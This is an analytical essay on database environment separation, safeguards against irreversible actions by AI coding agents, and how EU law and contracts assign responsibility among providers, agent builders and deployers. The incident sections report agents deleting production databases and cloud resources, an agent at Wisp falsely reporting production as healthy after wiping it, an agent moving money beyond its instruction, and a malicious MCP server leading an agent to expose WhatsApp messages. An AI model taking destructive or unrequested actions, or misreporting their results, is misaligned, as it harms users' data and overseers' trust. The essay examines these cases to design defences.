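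Changing a column's type can also fail on live data that the development database never contained. In the forum thread *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user who wanted to turn a free-text field into a fixed list of values expected publishing to break the existing entries. That complaint dates from when production databases were still in beta, and the preview now lets users check before publishing. The more the two databases differ, the less users can learn about production from a successful test in development. Another user in the thread had 84 tables in development and 71 in production. That difference was intentional, but the user reported that the databases had also diverged by accident.

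Some protections in the development database never reach production. Replit's publishing process doesn't copy triggers, the rules that a database runs automatically when data changes. If the agent adds a trigger that blocks the deletion of paid orders, every test in development will pass, but the published application will run without the trigger.

Replit's publishing settings also include an option to copy development data into the production database, and Replit warns that this overwrites any data already there. The option is useful for a first release but destructive later, so it would be safer if the service blocked it once production contained data.

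The biggest gap in this separation is the application's own code, which the agent writes and which runs with the production credential after publication. For example, a routine that deletes inactive customers might count anyone who hasn't logged in for a month as inactive. It might then delete two test accounts in development but 3,000 paying customers in production. Comparing the development and production schemas wouldn't reveal the problem, because the routine doesn't change the schema. Madden describes a check in Prisma 8 that rejects any deletion without a condition while the application is running. That check would stop code that deleted every customer, but it would allow this routine because the routine has a condition, even though the condition is too broad.

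### Trying changes on a branch

Database branching lets a provider offer realistic tests without risking the original database. A branch starts with the same contents as its parent database, but what the agent writes to the branch doesn't affect the parent. On Neon, a hosted version of Postgres, the two share stored data until one of them changes, so creating a branch is quick even for a large database.

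The preview in Replit's publishing process serves the same purpose, since it applies the migration to a temporary copy of production. Suppose a migration requires every customer to have a postcode. It works in development, where all 20 invented customers have one, but fails on a branch or preview of production because 40 real customers don't have one. The developer learns this before the migration runs on production itself.

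Prisma plans something similar for its own hosted databases. Its Migration Runner would copy the production database, apply the migration to the copy and report the outcome. It could also run the migration on production after taking a backup. The agent would have a token for requesting migrations but not the database password.

A database branch contains real customer information, so an agent that can read the branch can also leak that information, and the provider may need to mask names and addresses. The branch copies only the database, so an application that runs on it but uses the company's live e-mail account can send a test message to 5,000 real customers. The agent's credential should give access only to the branch, because a credential that manages the whole project could also delete the parent database.

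### The live database that Prisma used as a scratchpad

In late July 2026, news reports described a Claude Opus 5 agent that had mistaken a live database for a test database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) traces the story to a Reddit post by the user Alone_Ad_3375 and dates the incident to 28 July. One later write-up places it in early August, but Antipov had already reported it on 30 July.

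The developer had connected the agent to the live Supabase database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the schema by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To work out what the structure should be, older versions of Prisma replay all past migrations in a "shadow database". The shadow database is meant to be disposable, so Prisma empties it first without asking. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address.

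Prisma then reset all 22 tables, including those for users and reviews, and rebuilt the structure from an outdated folder of migrations. Two tables that the folder didn't describe were not recreated. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

The developer had given the agent production access from the start, so this wasn't a failure of separation. The agent may have correctly identified the database as live but misunderstood what the command would do to it, rather than confusing the two environments as reported in the headlines.

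That is what happened in an almost identical incident at Wisp, which had published its investigation 18 days earlier. *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* quotes the agent's session log. The agent's command used the variable `$PROD` for both the database to inspect and the shadow database. Just before running it, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards, it reported that production was healthy. A returning user who logged in 72 seconds after the command was given a new account because the old one no longer existed.

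Wisp's promotion path was sound, since its automated pipeline could run only two safe Prisma commands on production. The weak point was an owner-level production password, which someone had left in a settings file in a working folder after an earlier debugging session. The agent later worked in that folder. Wisp concluded that without the file, the same command would have reset a local database and done no damage.

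Prisma's documentation warns developers not to use the same address for the main and shadow databases. The tool could have refused identical addresses, which would have stopped the command at Wisp. That check would still miss some cases, because one database can have two addresses. Replit's production databases, for example, have a direct address and a second one with "-pooler" added. Prisma 8 makes this mistake impossible by comparing two versions of the schema offline, without a shadow database, though an agent with the production password can still damage the database in other ways.

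### Resources that environments share

Separation can also fail when two projects that look independent share a resource. Under Replit's older database system, copying an application also copied its `DATABASE_URL`, so the copy used the original's database even though it had its own name and code. Someone experimenting in the copy could change data that the original's users relied on. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026, almost a year after Masad announced automatic separation. Providers that add separation to an existing service should expect old connections like these to remain after they announce it.

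In a similar case on AWS, Claude Code erased the engineer Alexey Grigorev's production system, including a database with years of course records, when it was supposed to clean up duplicates. Grigorev had wanted a new website to share infrastructure with an existing one, although Claude had advised against it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. With a separate AWS account and credential for the new site, the clean-up could not have reached the old site's database.

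### Fix the environment in the credential

In each of these cases, something other than the credential suggested which environment an action would affect. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. Prisma treated a database as disposable because its address was in the field for a shadow database. Even accurate labels can confuse an agent. A Replit user who checks the workspace's settings may find `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production`, although the workspace uses the development database. The variable describes Replit's platform rather than the user's application.

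A provider should therefore tie each credential to one environment when issuing it, and determine the environment of every request from the credential alone. An argument such as `environment: "staging"` is still useful as a second check that can block a request, but it should never expand what the credential permits.

Checks inside the database are a weaker substitute for separate environments. Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database that records its schema version, and won't run a migration unless the marker matches the migration's starting version. This check will stop a migration with a wrong connection string, as Madden writes, but only if the two databases are at different versions. Staging and production often have the same version just before a release, and a migration meant for staging would then run on production if the connection string were wrong. To prevent this, the marker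 would need to record the environment as well as the version.

Deployers can test whether their environments are separate by first listing every credential that the agent's account can read, including those in old settings files. They then use each credential, from the agent's machine, to try to create an empty table in production. Every attempt should fail. They need to repeat the test periodically because someone may leave another password behind after debugging.

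## Who should own safeguards against irreversible agent actions

A deployer can find out which credentials give access to production, but can't add a recovery period to someone else's service. The service's provider can add one, but doesn't know whether the user wanted a particular deletion. Each safeguard therefore needs an owner who is responsible for building it and keeping it working. Who pays for the damage if it fails is a separate question, although the answer affects how hard the owner tries.

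### The argument for tool providers

The case for making providers responsible has four premises:

1. Only the provider knows what an operation will destroy.
2. Every call to the service passes through the provider, whichever agent sends it.
3. One fix in the service therefore protects the users of every agent.
4. Instructions in a prompt can't enforce anything.

The conclusion is that providers should own the safeguards against irreversible operations. Crane put this most clearly after the PocketOS deletion, in five demands that he thought any company should meet before marketing agent access to an API that can destroy data:

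- Destructive operations need a confirmation that the agent can't complete, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message.
- Customers can restrict tokens by operation, environment and resource.
- Backups are stored apart from the volume they copy.
- The company publishes how quickly it will recover lost data.
- The agent's system prompt isn't the only layer of safety, and the service itself enforces the limits.

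Having to type a name wouldn't stop an agent, and the list leaves out an undo period, which Railway added instead of a confirmation step. The demand for published recovery times deserves more attention than it has had. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes but still didn't know more than 30 hours later whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab's account of the changes at Railway doesn't commit the company to a recovery time.

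Crane blamed both Railway and Cursor. He pointed out that Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop calls from destroying production environments. An agent builder that advertises a guardrail encourages customers to rely on it, so the builder should own that guardrail whatever the provider does.

Providers can't always tell how much harm a deletion will do, and some deletions never pass through a provider. Railway could tell that the volume belonged to production and that its backups would disappear too, but not that car-rental desks needed the data on Saturday morning. A provider also has no way to know that a customer keeps real orders in an environment called "test". A coding agent that deletes files on a laptop can do so without calling a provider's API.

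Crane's premise about prompts is true, but it only rules out relying on the model to restrain itself. Safeguards could still be in the host, which is ordinary software. The better reason to put them in the service is that an agent with a shell and a token can bypass the host.

### The argument for agent builders

The agent builder's software holds the conversation, so it has the user's request, the earlier results and the list of other connected tools. If a user asks the agent to fix a login problem in staging and the agent requests a volume deletion, only this software has the information needed to detect the mismatch.

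A provider that adds an undo period also helps its existing customers, because ordinary scripts and people make the same mistakes as agents, as Atlassian's deletion of 883 sites showed. This weighs against another argument agent builders can make, that existing customers need APIs that carry out requests without asking for confirmation. Confirmation steps would break deployment scripts like those that rely on Railway's API, even at companies that don't use agents, and it seems unfair to burden those companies because of somebody else's unpredictable software.

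A more general argument comes from network design. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark considered a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A faulty disk or a bug in a computer along the way can corrupt the file even if the network checks the data on every link, so the receiving program has to compare the whole file with the original. The earlier checks can still save time by catching errors sooner.

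"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked data for errors as it crossed each link. One of the machines joining the links sometimes swapped two bytes while copying data internally, where the link checks didn't apply. Programmers had trusted the network, and some had to repair damaged source code by comparing it with old printouts.

Applied to agents, the end-to-end argument supports a check at each end of a tool call, one by the agent builder at the user's end and one by the service that holds the data. Only the user's end can establish whether the result is what the user wanted, and only the service can check whether a volume is in production or has changed since the agent last looked. The argument counts against relying on something in between, such as a security gateway that has neither the user's full conversation nor the provider's records.

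The agent builder's position also has a practical weakness. The builder's software may hold the user's request but rely on the model to interpret it, and the model is what made the mistake. A builder can have another model review each call, but the reviewer may misread the request in the same way. Few builders even act on the protocol's hints, which is a simpler job.

### What deployers control

Deployers choose which credentials to create, where to store them and which tools to connect to the same agent. They know which data they can't do without. They are also the only ones who can keep a copy with a different company, so that the data survives if the provider makes a mistake or closes the account. PocketOS's newest copy of this kind was three months old. A daily copy would have let the rental desks work on Saturday with at most a day's bookings missing.

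But a deployer can only choose from what the provider offers. Crane couldn't have created a Railway token limited to managing domains. Railway did let administrators turn on workspace policies called Guardrails, but Abdelwahab lists only two, which restrict public domains and network proxies. Turning on both would have given a customer no extra protection against deletion.

Safeguards that depend on deployers also tend to go unused, as suggested by the fact that only 17% of GitHub's users are in read-only mode. Abdelwahab adds that many of Railway's new customers arrive through an agent, and that their experience varies much more than the platform was designed for. Someone who has never heard of a production environment won't choose a token that excludes it. Deployers can reasonably be held to a choice only if the safer option was available and easy to recognise.

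### What 188 incidents can show

Counting past accidents might show who could have prevented most of them. For Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no attacker.

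Cyera sells security products for AI agents, including one called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if companies find these numbers alarming. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Three supposedly separate incidents each cost $47,000, so one story may have been counted more than once. The article also reports that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Crane had announced a month earlier that the data had been recovered.

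The collection still shows what kinds of accidents happen. Deletion was the largest group, with 65 of the 137 incidents that caused real-world damage. The deleted data included databases and cloud resources, where a provider could have delayed the deletion, but also files on people's own disks. One user reported that Claude Code deleted much of a Windows C: drive during 40 minutes without supervision. Halamish and Tokarev don't separate hosted data from local files, so their count can't show what share of the deletions better APIs would have prevented.

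Another 19 incidents involved money. In one, an agent stuck in a loop made 2.3 million API calls in a weekend. A provider can easily detect that, but one that charges per call has a financial reason not to intervene. Deployers need a spending limit they can set themselves.

### Three cases that test the arguments

Sometimes a call is valid but isn't what the user wanted. In another of Cyera's cases, a user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position. According to the user, the agent also moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, from an ordinary wallet to one for trading futures. The exchange had no reason to refuse a valid request to move money between a customer's own accounts. The agent builder's software had the user's instruction, so it could have asked the user before making the transfer.

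This counts against giving providers sole responsibility, but they can still help by offering an undo, which works whatever the user intended. Here the user could presumably have moved the money back, unless a trade had already lost it.

Harmless tools can also become dangerous when combined. The NSA describes how users gave GitHub's MCP tools blanket access to their repositories, which allowed malicious or compromised tools to copy private content into public repositories. GitHub provided both the reading and the publishing tools, so it could at least have offered narrower access.

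When an agent uses tools from several providers, the provider that carries out a harmful action may be unable to detect it. Researchers used a malicious server's descriptions to make an agent expose a user's WhatsApp messages, and the trusted WhatsApp server received what looked like normal requests. An undo period wouldn't have helped. Only the host, the application running the agent, had both servers' descriptions, so the agent builder has to own this problem. The deployer can reduce it by connecting fewer tools.

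Finally, a provider often can't distinguish an agent from a script. Railway could ask agents to identify themselves, but a request sent with curl wouldn't include the label. Separate tokens for agents would help only until an agent found a token meant for a person, as happened at PocketOS.

A provider can avoid having to distinguish agents from other callers by attaching the rule to the operation, as Railway did with its delay, which applies equally to people, scripts and agents. Requiring a human to confirm every destructive operation, as Crane demands, would work less well because it would also stop legitimate scripts.

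### What official guidance asks of each party

Government agencies have so far put most of the duties on the companies that build and run agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written in 2026 with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, addresses its advice to three groups:

| Stage | Main audience |
|---|---|
| Designing agents | Developers |
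| Developing agents | Developers and vendors |
| Deploying and operating agents | Vendors and operators |

No section addresses outside companies whose APIs the agent calls. They appear only as suppliers of third-party components, which others should vet and add to a list of approved tools and versions.

The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. They recommend requiring approval where errors could do serious damage, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. In one of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it does. The agencies' remedies include holding such requests for human review and running agents where they can't write to the logs.

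Under the guidance, operators should also classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. This is sensible, but an operator can't tell whether a deletion is reversible without knowing how long the provider keeps the data. The guidance doesn't call for providers to publish this, and the Model Context Protocol has no field for it, so operators have to rely on documentation or run a test.

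The NSA's May 2026 guidance on MCP quotes the project's admission that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." We would expect this from the end-to-end argument, since the protocol only carries messages between the two ends. The NSA notes that the protocol leaves access control and detailed logging to whoever implements it. Many implementations have no authentication, and those that have it often don't distinguish permission to read from permission to delete.

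The NSA asks tool providers to make every tool check its inputs against a schema, the expected range of values and the context in which the tool will use them. But it leaves protection against repeated requests mainly to the client, and Li's experiments suggest that client-side protection works poorly without the service's help. The NSA also warns against treating the protocol's risks as isolated problems that a patch at one interface can fix, which is a fair objection to Crane's emphasis on the API.

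Both documents are mainly for organisations deciding whether and how to adopt agents, which probably explains why they focus on what adopters should do. That focus is weak evidence that providers have no duties.

### The cheapest way to avoid the accident

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that when several parties could have prevented an accident, the law should generally place the cost on the "cheapest cost avoider", regardless of who behaved badly. This is the party that can reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions most cheaply.

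Suppose that 10,000 customers of a hosting company use agents, and that mistaken deletions cost them $3 million a year. The figures here are invented:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| The provider delays deletions by 48 hours | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $0.7 million |
| 40 agent builders each spend $25,000 on checks for this API | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
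| Each customer spends four hours, at $50 an hour, on tokens and backups | $2.0 million | $0.8 million | $2.8 million |

The provider is the better owner mainly because it does the work once. If each of the 41 hosts and kits in Yao and colleagues' study needed its own rules for each of the 950 or more servers in Claude's directory, their builders would have to write nearly 39,000 sets of rules, compared with about 950 if each provider protected its own service. A trustworthy label for reversibility would narrow the gap, since each host could apply one general rule to all the servers.

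Under the same test, the host rather than the provider should own safeguards against dangerous combinations of tools. The host can track private data across all the connected tools with one mechanism, while a provider can't see the rest of the session. The deployer should own copies kept with another company, because it can arrange them most easily. Applying the test to agent safety as a whole would be misleading, so it has to be applied to each safeguard separately.

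The party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost also needs a reason to act. In the invented example, the provider spends $200,000 and its customers save $2.5 million. The provider may spend the money to protect its reputation, as Railway did after the PocketOS story spread. Otherwise the incentive has to come from contracts or the law.

### Who pays under EU law and provider terms

The European Union's new rules on defective products give providers some of that incentive, but mostly for harm to consumers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product even when customers use it over the internet. The directive covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, a date corrected in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum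 to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026).

Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy their cloud storage and it erases their family photographs. A company that sells the agent under its own name counts as its manufacturer. If the agent came with a connector to the storage service, that service may count as a component, and its provider can also be liable if a defect in the service made the agent defective. If both companies are liable, the owner can claim the full amount from either.

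An agent builder is responsible for a component only if it supplied the component or agreed to the connection. Making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands doesn't count as agreement. The builder is therefore probably not responsible for a service that the user connected alone. The user could still claim against the service's provider if the service is itself a defective product. How courts will apply this to an API is uncertain, because the Directive covers software but not services as such.

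Several of the rules bear directly on tool design:

- A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Documentation that describes a deletion as permanent would not be a complete defence.
- Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with this one. A provider that publishes an MCP server can hardly call agents unforeseeable.
- A component's manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the larger product. A storage provider could argue that the fault lay in the agent.
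- Lost data doesn't automatically count as a financial loss if the victim can get it back at no cost, for instance from a backup. Soft delete can therefore reduce what a provider owes.
- Compensation may be lower if the victim was also at fault, which might include leaving a powerful key in an unprotected file.

Companies can't use their terms to exclude this liability towards the injured person. But only natural persons can claim, and the loss of data used for professional purposes doesn't count, even if the owner also used it privately. Neither a European company in PocketOS's position nor the car-rental businesses that depended on it would get compensation under the Directive.

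Purely financial losses don't count either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with JPMorgan Chase's 13 October warning that customers who give an agent their login details bear any resulting losses. This puts the whole risk on the deployer. It may encourage customers not to share their passwords, but it doesn't protect a customer whose agent makes a mistake with access the bank approved.

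Business customers mostly depend on their contracts. Standard terms for cloud services commonly cap damages at about what the customer paid over the previous year and exclude lost data and profits. Under that cap, a company that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, however long the outage lasted. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but a cap like this would leave little to recover. It would also give the provider little financial reason to prevent the loss, even if it could do so more cheaply than anyone else.

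The EU proposed separate rules for harm caused by AI but later withdrew them. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with agents have revived the debate, including over how to assign responsibility among the many companies behind one AI product. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided in October over bringing such rules back. For now, a business that wants to hold its provider to an undo period should have it written into the contract.

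### An owner for each safeguard

A reasonable rule is to give each safeguard to the party that has the information and the ability to enforce it. If several parties qualify, it should go to the one that can do so at the lowest cost. Where possible, a different company should own the fallback, so that one company's mistake doesn't disable both.

| Safeguard | Owner | Reason | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
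| Undo period on every interface | Tool provider | Only the provider can keep data after accepting a deletion | The deployer restores a separate copy |
| Backups that survive the deletion | Tool provider | It controls what a deletion removes | The deployer restores a separate copy |
| Copy held by another company | Deployer | It knows which data matters and can choose another company | The provider's disaster copies |
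| Narrow, clearly explained credentials | Tool provider | Customers can't create limits that the service doesn't support | The deployer runs a server that holds the key and accepts only certain calls |
| Choosing credentials and keeping others away from the agent | Deployer | It knows the task and controls the machine | The provider makes new credentials narrow and short-lived |
| Previews and checks for outdated or repeated requests | Tool provider | It has the current data and a record of past calls | The host stores version labels and request keys |
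| Accurate descriptions and labels | Tool provider | It knows what its code does | The host treats unlabelled tools as dangerous |
| Approval of operations that nobody can undo | Tool provider | The agent can't avoid a check inside the service | The host asks the user |
| Checking that a call fits the user's request | Agent builder | Its software holds the conversation | The provider's undo period |
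| Preventing dangerous combinations of tools | Agent builder | Its software handles every tool in the session | The deployer connects fewer tools |
| Protecting files on the user's computer | Agent builder | No outside service handles the deletion | The deployer uses a restricted account and backups |
| Spending and rate limits | Tool provider | It can count every call | The deployer uses a prepaid balance or a card with a limit |
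| Emergency contact and published recovery times | Tool provider | Only its staff can reach its internal copies | The deployer rehearses working from its own copy |
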